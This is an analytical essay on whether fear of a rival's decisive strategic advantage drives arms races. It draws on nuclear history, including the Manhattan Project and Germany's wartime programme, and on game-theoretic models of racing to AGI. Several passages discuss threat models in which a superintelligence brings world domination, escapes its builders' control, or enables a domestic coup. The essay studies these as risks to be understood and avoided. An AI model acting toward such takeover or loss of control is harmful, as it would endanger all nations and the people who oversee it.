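# Does fear of a rival's decisive strategic advantage cause arms races? The nuclear record and competition over advanced AI

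## The claim that fear of a decisive advantage leads to arms races

An arms race is a contest in which two or more rivals build up weapons quickly, each in response to the other. Britain and Germany ran one in battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran a much longer one in nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Scholars' explanations for arms races range from aggressive aims to honest mistakes by frightened governments. Artificial intelligence has revived an old explanation, which is that if a technology could let one state dominate all the others, no state can risk a rival getting it first, so they all must hurry.

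Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find this reasoning in company statements, a White House plan and a 2024 report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, so the comparison is a reason to check the reasoning against the nuclear record, which covers more than eighty years and includes states that raced, states that built slowly and states that gave up.

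### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It means a lead, in technology or otherwise, large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Advocates of racing rarely use Bostrom's words. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage" in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Mateusz, in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats these as the same idea, which is accurate for most purposes.

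The standard for a decisive strategic advantage is high. Two states that can destroy each other do not dominate each other, and the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may require safety from any existing or future attack. Whether a technology is decisive also depends on the opposition. One that could conquer the world of the year 1000 might achieve little today. Mateusz adds that the United States was stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq by every measure and still did not get what it wanted. Iraq is a doubtful example, since the invasion did remove the government, and in all three wars the United States fought within practical and moral limits that a frightened great power might drop. Still, being much stronger than a rival is different from being able to dominate it, and a government that talks about a rival's domination may only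 fear that the rival will become much stronger.

What a frightened state should do also depends heavily on how the advantage arises. The first state to reach some level of technology might dominate even rivals a step behind, or it might need a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the second possibility with numbered levels of AI capability, where a state at level 30 could perhaps dominate one at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. If reaching the level first is enough, coming second by a month may be as bad as never having competed. If the winner needs a large lead, a rival can stay safe by trailing closely, and it can keep up partly by theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the top level reliably stops a determined and well-funded state.

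A small lead can become a large one if progress speeds up. Bostrom imagined two projects that each take a year to reach superintelligence, one starting six months before the other. Progress is slow for nine months, then fast for three, when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. The leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the fast stage. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument from the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 deaths and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. If superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, he argues, a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive, and so might a lead of months if takeoff were very rapid. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

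Some writers also expect the advantage to last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements to this effect, including one about a possible "phase change" after which the leader could keep its position indefinitely. Much of the urgency in the argument for racing comes from the prospect of a permanent advantage, which, unlike a temporary one, would leave the loser no chance to catch up.

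### Races, proliferation and the security dilemma

A state is racing when it puts speed in developing a capability ahead of cost, safety or agreement because a rival might get there first. Unlike an arms race, racing can involve only one state, because the rival may have stopped or never started. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product. A decisive advantage would be a finish line, whereas the buildup of nuclear arsenals often had none and could go on for decades.

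According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars mostly decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. But they accept that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military AI.

Nuclear proliferation takes two forms. Horizontal proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them, as when France built its first bomb. Vertical proliferation is growth in the number or quality of a nuclear-armed state's weapons. Fear of domination could in principle drive either. A state without nuclear weapons may build them because it fears a nuclear-armed neighbour, and a state with a large arsenal may expand or improve it because it fears that a rival's improvements will make that arsenal useless.

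That second fear is mostly of a first strike, an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive such an attack to retaliate, for instance on submarines that the attacker cannot find. Where both sides have this capability, neither can expect to dominate the other by force, because the other could destroy its cities in retaliation. So a technology would give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it removed that power's second strike. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do so, with better sensors to find the submarines, missile defences produced in vast numbers, and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage launchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this,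 because he thinks even a superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures.

The usual explanation for why frightened states arm against each other is the security dilemma, which the international relations scholar John Herz named in 1950. One state takes steps to make itself safer, other states cannot tell whether the steps are defensive, and they respond in kind, so everyone may end up less safe although nobody wanted a fight. Robert Jervis argued in the 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" that the problem is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and preparations for one look like preparations for the other. It nearly disappears when defence has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation are easy to tell apart. A technology that might bring world domination would seem to create a dilemma close to the worst case. AI is also harder to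 count than planes and missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

Jervis's example of Britain and Germany before 1914 shows that a feared advantage can affect what governments do even if it isn't real. Strategists of the time believed that attack had the advantage over defense. The war proved them wrong, but the belief had already shaped their governments' decisions.

Mateusz further divides the question of truth into three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that it may be possible in theory to build an AI that gives a superpower a decisive advantage. The second is that the United States could build one under present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment. The third is that trying is the best bet once rivals have reacted. Someone can accept the first and reject the others. If two states race for an advantage that proves unattainable, both may end up heavily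 armed and unable to dominate the other, roughly as the nuclear powers did. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that, in a crisis, even groundless fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that fear of domination causes races may mean any of three things:

1. The fear is sufficient. Any state that fears a rival's decisive advantage, and has the means to race, will race.
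2. The fear is necessary. No state races without it.
3. The fear raises the chance of racing. Whether a particular state races depends on other things too.

Aschenbrenner comes close to holding that the fear is enough to cause an arms race. Aschenbrenner argues that governments that understand superintelligence well enough to worry about its dangers will also understand that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. Each therefore has a strong motive to break any agreement in secret and reach superintelligence first, and each knows that its rival has the same motive. A treaty under those conditions would be "extremely unstable".

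Aschenbrenner contrasts an AI treaty with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. A country that cheated by building a few hundred more would have gained little. If both had gone down to zero, the first to cheat might have gained a decisive advantage, and Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would carry the same risk.

Aschenbrenner qualifies this position in ways that critics sometimes leave out. It applies if the race is tight. Once the United States is clearly going to win, Aschenbrenner expects China to accept a deal that includes a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits. Aschenbrenner also accepts that Beijing might bungle its effort or stifle AI with regulation, but warns against counting on it. *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, presents the position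 with fewer qualifications. It argues that the first mover's advantage turns a stalemate into a "sprint", in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's success more.

To refute the claim that fear of a rival's decisive advantage is sufficient to cause a race, it would be enough to find one government that had this fear and could have raced, but did something else. The difficulty is showing that the government was afraid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the case for racing to AGI: that it is feasible soon, that controlling it brings a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or is likely to. A government that rejects any of these has little reason to hurry, so its restraint is not evidence against Aschenbrenner's claim. But a defender of the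 claim cannot treat every case of restraint as proof that the government was not afraid. Whether it was afraid has to be established from other evidence, such as intelligence estimates or minutes written before the decision.

There is some reason to doubt that fear of a rival's decisive advantage is enough to cause an arms race. Rendall and colleagues note that states with this fear have resorted to preventive war, attacking the rival before it could gain the advantage. Aschenbrenner too expects large incentives to strike first. A state that bombs its rival's laboratories has acted on the fear without having to race. Formal models do not show that fear is enough either. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a race is the only stable outcome under some conditions but not others.

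Few people think that racing requires fear of domination specifically. The nearest position in the nuclear literature is that insecurity in general explains the spread of the bomb. Ogilvie-White (1996) quotes the political scientist Bradley Thayer's "bold claim" that "the cause of the spread of nuclear weapons is clear". *Understanding Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) recounts that Thayer considered prestige, bureaucratic pressure and the pull of available technology, and found each inadequate as a major cause. In a passage that South Asian Voices reproduces, Scott Sagan called the focus on national security "dangerously inadequate" and added two other models. In one, the weapons serve domestic and bureaucratic interests. In the other, building or forgoing them symbolizes a state's modernity and identity.

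Even if Thayer were entirely right, it would not follow that fear of a decisive advantage is necessary for an arms race. A state may want a bomb because it fears losing a border province to a larger army, even if it doesn't expect any rival to dominate the world. A single state that raced for prestige, for the sake of its own weapons laboratories, or out of some smaller fear would refute the necessity claim. Ogilvie-White's warning about evidence applies here, because governments in the established nuclear states have been more open about their programmes, and conclusions drawn from them may not fit states whose motives are much harder to document.

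Rendall and colleagues make the weakest and most defensible version of the claim. They argue that the mere possibility that superintelligence could allow a takeover of the world "risks setting off an intense security dilemma and arms race". They think the United States and China can still avert this race, and doubt that it has clearly begun. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. States can also share safety research, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

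What governments say can increase or reduce this fear. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if American talk of a race takes hold. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply posted on the EA Forum, goes further, arguing that Aschenbrenner's story makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. If so, a prediction of racing is not independent evidence that racing was inevitable.

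The claim is hard to test because it is about probability, so no single case can refute it. It would be false if states that feared a rival's decisive advantage raced no more often than otherwise similar states that did not. A test must therefore include governments that considered a weapon but never started building it, and these leave fewer records than governments that built one. It must also account for other differences between states with dangerous rivals and states without them, such as wealth and alliances.

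### Four questions for each case

To compare cases as different as wartime Germany and present-day China, the same four questions apply to each.

1. What did the state's leaders fear? They may have feared domination, a first strike, the loss of an ally or merely a loss of standing. It matters too whether they thought a rival needed only to reach some level of technology or needed a long lead.
2. Was the fear correct? This has two parts, since a fear can be reasonable on the evidence of the day and still turn out false when the archives open.
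3. What else could the state have done? It might have negotiated limits, attacked or sabotaged the rival's programme, or built a modest force able to survive a first strike. It might have relied on a nuclear umbrella, a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend it. Sometimes the realistic alternative was to wait and find out more.
4. What did it do? Building a weapon is not by itself racing. A government that spends fifteen years and a small budget on its first bomb has added to horizontal proliferation, but unless it put speed ahead of cost, safety or agreement because of a rival, it did not race.

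## When fear of losing makes racing the best reply

A government can fear a rival's decisive advantage and still have no good reason to race. To get from the fear to the race, it needs five premises:

1. The technology would give its holder a decisive advantage.
2. A rival can get it.
3. Racing improves the government's own odds.
4. No other response does better, whether deterrence, an alliance, a preventive attack or an agreement that each side can verify.
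5. The government acts on this reasoning.

If any of these is false, the inference fails. The state may still race, but fear of domination won't be enough to explain it.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast on AI is not clearly good even for selfish reasons, though it can seem obvious that racing improves one's own odds. Racing can backfire if the technology harms its own builder. It can also push a rival to speed up when it would otherwise have moved slowly.

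Whether governments act on this reasoning depends on politics. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the argument for racing to superintelligence assumes that states are fairly rational and know what superintelligence could do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds that a ruling party has to win elections, so it may not do what is best for the nation in the long run.

Most of the mathematical work is about whether some other response does better than racing. Mutual restraint is the hard case because holding back is much less attractive if the rival doesn't do the same.

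### A simple model of two states

Suppose two states decide at the same moment whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one builds, it loses control of the superintelligence with probability q, a catastrophe in which both states get D. Otherwise the builder wins and gets W, while the other state loses and gets L. If both build, each has an even chance of winning and q stays the same. W is positive, while L and D are negative.

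If its rival holds back, a state can expect (1 − q)W + qD from building and 0 from holding back too. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, meaning neither state gains by breaking it alone, when q is at least W/(W + |D|). If winning is worth 1 and catastrophe −9, this threshold is 10%. It would be 50% if catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it were 99 times as bad.

Here are one state's payoffs on either side of the 10% threshold, with losing worth −1 (own calculations):

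| | Catastrophe risk 5% | Catastrophe risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival holds back | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It holds back, the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by building, whether or not the other builds, so both build and get −0.45, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat it as the model underlying the case for racing to AGI.

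At 20% the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Building is still the best reply to a rival that builds, because −1.80 is better than −2.60, but it is no longer the best reply to a rival that holds back. The game now has two stable outcomes, one where both states build and one where neither does, and both states prefer the second.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that the outcome depends heavily on whether the game includes catastrophe. Root first models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each sabotages the other. Adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

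The threshold does not depend on L, the harm from losing. If the rival is holding back, nobody is about to lose to it, so the size of that harm is no reason to break an agreement that is working.

Fear of losing matters as soon as a state doubts that its rival will hold back. Let p be the chance that the rival does. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, with losing worth −1, holding back is worth −2.60(1 − p) and building is worth −1.00p − 1.80(1 − p). Holding back is better if p is at least 44%. If losing is worth −3 instead, p has to be at least 62%. So a government that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of holding back should hold back in the first case and build in the second.

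The same calculation gives the trust that a state needs at other levels of risk (own calculations):

| | Risk 15% | Risk 20% | Risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is worth −1 | 63% | 44% | 11% |
| Losing is worth −3 | 77% | 62% | 20% |
| Losing is worth −9, the same as catastrophe | 89% | 80% | 38% |

The bottom row applies to a government that sees foreign domination as the end of the nation. Katzke and Futerman think a state that puts its survival first would see being at a rival's total mercy as about as bad as human extinction. Such a state can still do best by holding back, but if the risk of catastrophe is modest, it must trust its rival a great deal.

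Trust may also be more fragile than these percentages suggest. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* describes the prisoner's dilemma as an extreme stag hunt, in which a player is so hostile that it prefers war whatever the other does. Few states may be that hostile, but a peaceful state can't be sure its rival isn't one of them. Baliga and Sjostrom (2001), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that even a tiny chance of facing a rival that always arms can make an arms race certain. The most nervous states arm as a precaution, which gives slightly less nervous states a reason to arm, and so on until every state has armed. They also find that if that chance is small enough, talks beforehand can bring the probability of a race close to zero, even though nothing binds either side to what it says.

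Most people who worry about AI races believe that hurrying makes catastrophe more likely, which the simple model leaves out. Suppose a lone builder runs a 20% risk of catastrophe and losing is worth −1. If a two-sided race raised the risk above about 29%, a state would do better to hold back even if it knew that its rival was building. If losing were worth −3, the risk would have to exceed 40% before holding back was better (own calculations). Greater fear of losing can therefore again make racing the better choice.

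Nuclear weapons fit a prisoner's dilemma more easily than superintelligence does, because their danger lies mostly in their use. Building a bomb carries little risk of a catastrophe for both states. Suppose a bomb costs 1 and lets its only owner take 2 from the other state. Each state then does better by building, whatever the other does, but if both build, each has spent 1 and gained nothing. If a state with a nuclear rival went without a bomb, fear that building one would cause a shared catastrophe is therefore unlikely to be the reason. The bomb may have cost more than it was worth to that state, or the state may have had other protection.

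### If somebody will build it anyway

In the simple model, restraint prevents superintelligence from being built. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume instead that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each country chooses only between a baseline pace and a faster pace with less attention to risk. The country that gets there first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c when AGI arrives. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, below one half.

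A country that accelerates against a baseline rival raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If its value exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its value is smaller than c, they are in a coordination game with the same two stable outcomes as the stag hunt.

In this model, fear of losing does move the threshold, because one country comes second even when both go slowly. If coming first is worth 10 and x is 25%, accelerating gains a country 1 when coming second is worth 6, but 2 when coming second is worth only 2. A shared cost of 1.5 outweighs the first gain but not the second, so restraint is stable only in the first case (own calculation).

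The better assumption for AI depends on the kind of agreement. The simple model resembles a treaty that stops superintelligence altogether. Abraham and colleagues' model resembles a treaty that lets both sides keep developing AI carefully, and fear of coming second would strain that kind of treaty even if everyone complied.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and ordinary AI earns returns until it does. If AGI probably won't arrive soon, those returns matter a lot to the countries' choices. Two countries that earn more when both go slowly than when both accelerate can then stay slow, because each knows that if it accelerates, the other will accelerate permanently. This threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing, and it deters less as AGI gets closer.

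In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses can similarly still lose, because a pause is a temporary halt to make development as safe as possible. In the paper's model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. C is the harm from a catastrophe, on the same scale.

If two evenly matched states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable once C reaches about 1.6. The threshold falls to about 0.8 if W is 0.7. It also falls to about 0.8 if the winner still takes everything but technological uncertainty doubles, because a sprint is then less likely to succeed. In the original winner-takes-all case, when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same. Above about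 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced (own calculations from the paper's formulas).

When one state is ahead, it may pause while its rival races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states followed the same policy, and C is 2. Whatever the other does, the leader then does best by pausing and the laggard by racing, since cutting corners is the laggard's best hope of catching up (own calculation). At the same C, two evenly matched states could both pause.

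### If the rival is already racing

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) analyzes a race already under way, in which each state must choose between deploying AGI first and following. If the leader's AGI turns out to be misaligned, both states suffer the same ruin. The expected loss from ruin therefore lowers the payoffs for leading and following equally, so it gives a state no reason to let its rival go first, however large the catastrophe.

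Suppose AGI costs 1 to deploy, has an 80% chance of being safe, and gives all its benefits to the leader. Leading is then better than following if AGI is worth more than 1.25. But if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 9, deployment is worthwhile in itself only if AGI is worth more than 3.5. Between those two values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", states deploy even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. Increasing the loss from catastrophe to 99 raises the upper limit of this region to 26 but leaves the lower limit at 1.25 (own calculations).

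Catastrophe risk also cancels out in the simple model when a state knows that its rival will build, because the state faces the same risk whether it builds or not. Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion by assuming that someone will deploy. That assumption is reasonable late in a race, but we can't conclude from it that the race had to start.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state survives if it waits but suffers retaliation if it launches a first strike that fails. The danger comes from attacking, so the more destructive a war would be, the more strongly states are deterred from starting one.

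Since fear of coming second drives Tan's result, sharing the prize can weaken the incentive to race. In the example with catastrophe at 9, promising the follower 40% of the benefits would be enough to remove the suicide region (own calculation). A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to finish first, and that reason gets stronger as the possible catastrophe gets larger.

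Competition can also push companies into a race they expect to regret. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the model includes enough firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of a rival outweighs a danger to everyone. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than loss of control. A state that cares only about its survival would build the system, accepting the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one. But if American restraint, backed by inspections, brought the 20% risk below 10%, the same reasoning would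 favour stopping.

States that race must also decide how careful to be. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a contest in which work on safety slows a state down. "Enmity" is the paper's term for how bad losing would be, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the extreme case, the smallest lead decides the race and each state knows the other's capability. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster is then its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 100%. With a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 40% if enmity is 0.5 and 67% if enmity is 0.9 (own calculation). So even where a race would happen anyway, greater fear of losing makes it more dangerous.

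Better information about a rival can reduce competition if it shows that the two states are far apart, but it can also lead them to cut corners if it shows that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. If luck plays a larger part, openness is safer. One of their examples is the space race. President Eisenhower gave little priority to the speed of the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed within four months. The danger of revealing a close race complicates the usual advice to build trust through inspections, since inspectors who confirm that a rival is complying may also learn how close behind it is.

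### If restraint changes what the rival does

Katzke and Futerman think racing to superintelligence is so dangerous that mutual restraint is each state's first choice. Besides war and loss of control, they worry that whoever commands a system that can overwhelm foreign armies could use it to stage a coup at home. An American victory in the race might therefore end American democracy.

They illustrate the argument with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, the payoffs are 2 and 0, and the 2 must go to the racer for the game to be the stag hunt they describe. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same (own calculation). This helps explain why they think verification could work even if it is far from perfect. But the 11% depends on how much more they value mutual restraint than the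 other outcomes. Someone who thinks racing is less dangerous would need more confidence that the rival will hold back, and therefore better inspections.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum build their case in stages, which makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. These are three of their payoff tables, from one state's point of view:

| | The view of those who favour racing | After lowering the value of racing | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
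|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The left-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle column, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing because of its dangers and because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race.

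The stag hunt appears only in the right-hand column, where they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the rival is at least one-third likely to hold back (own calculation). They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. But even the order depends on cooperation delivering the benefits they hope for, which advocates of racing doubt.

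Their other argument doesn't depend on the higher value for cooperation. They contend that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, because racing can persuade the rival that it has to keep up. Suppose the rival would hold back 50% of the time if the state holds back, but only 10% of the time if it races. Restraint is then worth 1.5 and racing 1.2, even with the payoffs in the middle column. With the payoffs in the left-hand column, racing is still worth more, by 2.2 to 1.5 (own calculations). A one-shot game leaves out this influence because both players choose without seeing what the other does, whereas real governments can watch each other for years.

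Whether restraint calms a rival depends on what the rival wants. The political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. He writes in *Fear Factor* (2024) that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, partly by strengthening one's military advantages. With an insecure state, the same measures may set off a security dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is therefore strongest when the rival is mainly afraid, because a greedy rival might see restraint as an opportunity.

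### Rational and suboptimal arming

A state can have a real enemy and still arm more than it should. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that if a state's situation requires a build-up, arming is its best policy, even if it provokes a war. A build-up that doesn't suit the situation, and any race that follows, will leave the state less secure. Glaser thinks these suboptimal races are the ones that make war unnecessarily likely.

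Telling the two kinds apart requires looking at how easily a state can defend itself as well as at the size of its rival's forces, as GW Research (2012) explains in an account of Glaser's theory. Distance helps, especially across water, and so does a second-strike capability, even against a much richer and more powerful adversary. A state with these advantages often doesn't need to match its rival weapon for weapon. If it tries anyway, fear of domination is a poor justification, and the real cause may be domestic, such as a military service that wants a larger budget or a manufacturer that wants orders.

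A mistake in reasoning can also cause a race. In March 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence on extending a railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, on the Persian frontier. Britain and Russia were rivals in the region. Nicholson compared the alternatives and concluded that Britain should favour the extension, but he did not mention the possibility that neither side would build railways there.

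## The Manhattan Project and the German programme, 1939–1945

In the winter of 1938–39, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Physicists abroad soon realised that this process, called fission, might release enough energy for a bomb. In a PBS film, Richard Rhodes, who wrote *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, says they feared Hitler would get one first because the discovery had been made in Germany. Several of the scientists who worried most were refugees of Jewish descent.

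### The fear of a German bomb

Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a warning to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939, which reached him in mid-October, after the war had started. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939) said that one bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. Einstein had little evidence about Germany. He knew that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines, and that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, belonged to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. He asked only for a go-between for the government and the physicists, a supply of ore, and some money for laboratories.

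Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Birmingham, argued in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that Britain should start work on an atomic bomb at once, even if it never intended to attack with it. They explained how a bomb could work if someone separated out uranium-235, the rare form that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. They thought a pound or so would be enough, which was a serious underestimate. They had no information that anyone else had thought of such a bomb, but they reasoned that Germany might already be building one because the relevant theory was all in print. They believed no shelter could protect a whole population, and wrote that "The most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb." Separating the uranium would take months at best, so Britain could not wait until it knew that Germany had the weapon.

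This argument holds whether or not Germany has a programme. If building a bomb in response would take longer than any warning is likely to give, a government has to decide before it has evidence of a rival's programme. Frisch and Peierls suggested ways of checking, such as tracking German uranium purchases and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, who had invented what they considered the best separation method. They also doubted that Britain would want to use a weapon that was bound to kill so many civilians. They wanted the bomb as a deterrent, and Britain did not need to finish first for it to serve as one.

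The German army's weapons office, Army Ordnance, set up a nuclear programme in September 1939 and took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. That winter Werner Heisenberg, probably the leading theoretical physicist still in Germany, reported that a nuclear reactor was feasible and that almost pure uranium-235 would be an explosive far more powerful than any other (Walker 2005, *Eine Waffenschmiede?*). In July 1940 Weizsäcker added that a reactor would produce a new element, now called plutonium, which would also explode and would be easier to separate than uranium-235 (Walker 2005).

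### The decision to build

The British government formed the MAUD Committee to follow up the memorandum. In July 1941 the committee reported that a uranium bomb would work, that Britain could have one by the end of 1943, and that it was "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". The committee's findings were a reason to build the bomb beyond protection against a German one. Roosevelt approved an American programme that October.

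In April 1941 the physicist Rudolf Ladenburg had already passed a warning from Berlin to an American official, Lyman Briggs, that many German physicists were working hard on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg, and that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work but the United States should hurry. Walker finds that Heisenberg's work is well documented and that he never delayed it. The rest of the message was closer to the truth, although only a few dozen scientists were involved in the German effort.

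American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). On 22 June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The first American bombs were not due until a year after that. Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany, and assumed that German scientists were as clever as his own and might have started earlier. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but points out that it also supported Compton's case for speeding up his own project.

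The Manhattan Project formally began that August. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts its cost at about $2 billion and its peak workforce at 125,000. In 1944 it took 0.4% of American gross domestic product, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. The project built three kinds of plant to enrich uranium and reactors to make plutonium, and borrowed over 12,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for its magnets. The government was racing, in that it paid heavily for speed because it thought Germany might finish first.

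### Why Germany did not race

On 5 December 1941, two days before Pearl Harbor, German Army Ordnance called in the directors of its uranium institutes. It asked for the first time when nuclear weapons would be ready and whether they could affect the outcome of the war. Germany had seemed to be winning without them until that autumn, but its invasion of the Soviet Union had since stalled, and it had to prepare its economy for a long war.

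German scientists said that a bomb was possible in principle but would need vast resources and would not come soon. Army Ordnance concluded that nuclear weapons would not win the war for either side, and passed the research to a civilian body, the Reich Research Council. Walker, in *Nazis and the Bomb*, calls the decision reasonable: laboratory research continued, without the industrial effort that a bomb required.

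According to the Bulletin article, Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942, but Walker writes that the army made the main decision months earlier. In June, Heisenberg lectured to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and made almost the same argument that Compton would make 18 days later. He said that many of America's best laboratories were working on the problem, so Germany could hardly abandon it. He added that if the war with America lasted several more years, nuclear energy might suddenly decide it. Speer supported the research, but it stayed small.

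Lack of money cannot fully explain why Germany spent so little on its nuclear programme. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the programme, about one five-hundredth of the cost of the Manhattan Project at the 1940 exchange rate (own calculation). Yet Germany spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, which they think strained its economy about as much as the Manhattan Project strained America's. The rocket improved on a known technology, whereas nobody had yet shown that a chain reaction could sustain itself.

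Historians disagree about how much the German scientists understood. Walker regards the two countries' projects as comparable until the summer of 1942. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, objects that British and American reports had by then covered critical mass, triggering and practical engineering, and that Germany had nothing equivalent. Both can be partly right. Reactor experiments in Leipzig and Chicago reached a similar stage in mid-1942, although the Americans had far more material. But the Germans had hardly studied how a bomb would work, which Popp and colleagues consider the most important reason Germany never began a bomb programme. Without something like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, officials had no basis for committing large sums.

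They also doubt that a German programme would have succeeded. A uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready by 1944 if Germany had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940, but it had just defeated France and saw no need for them.

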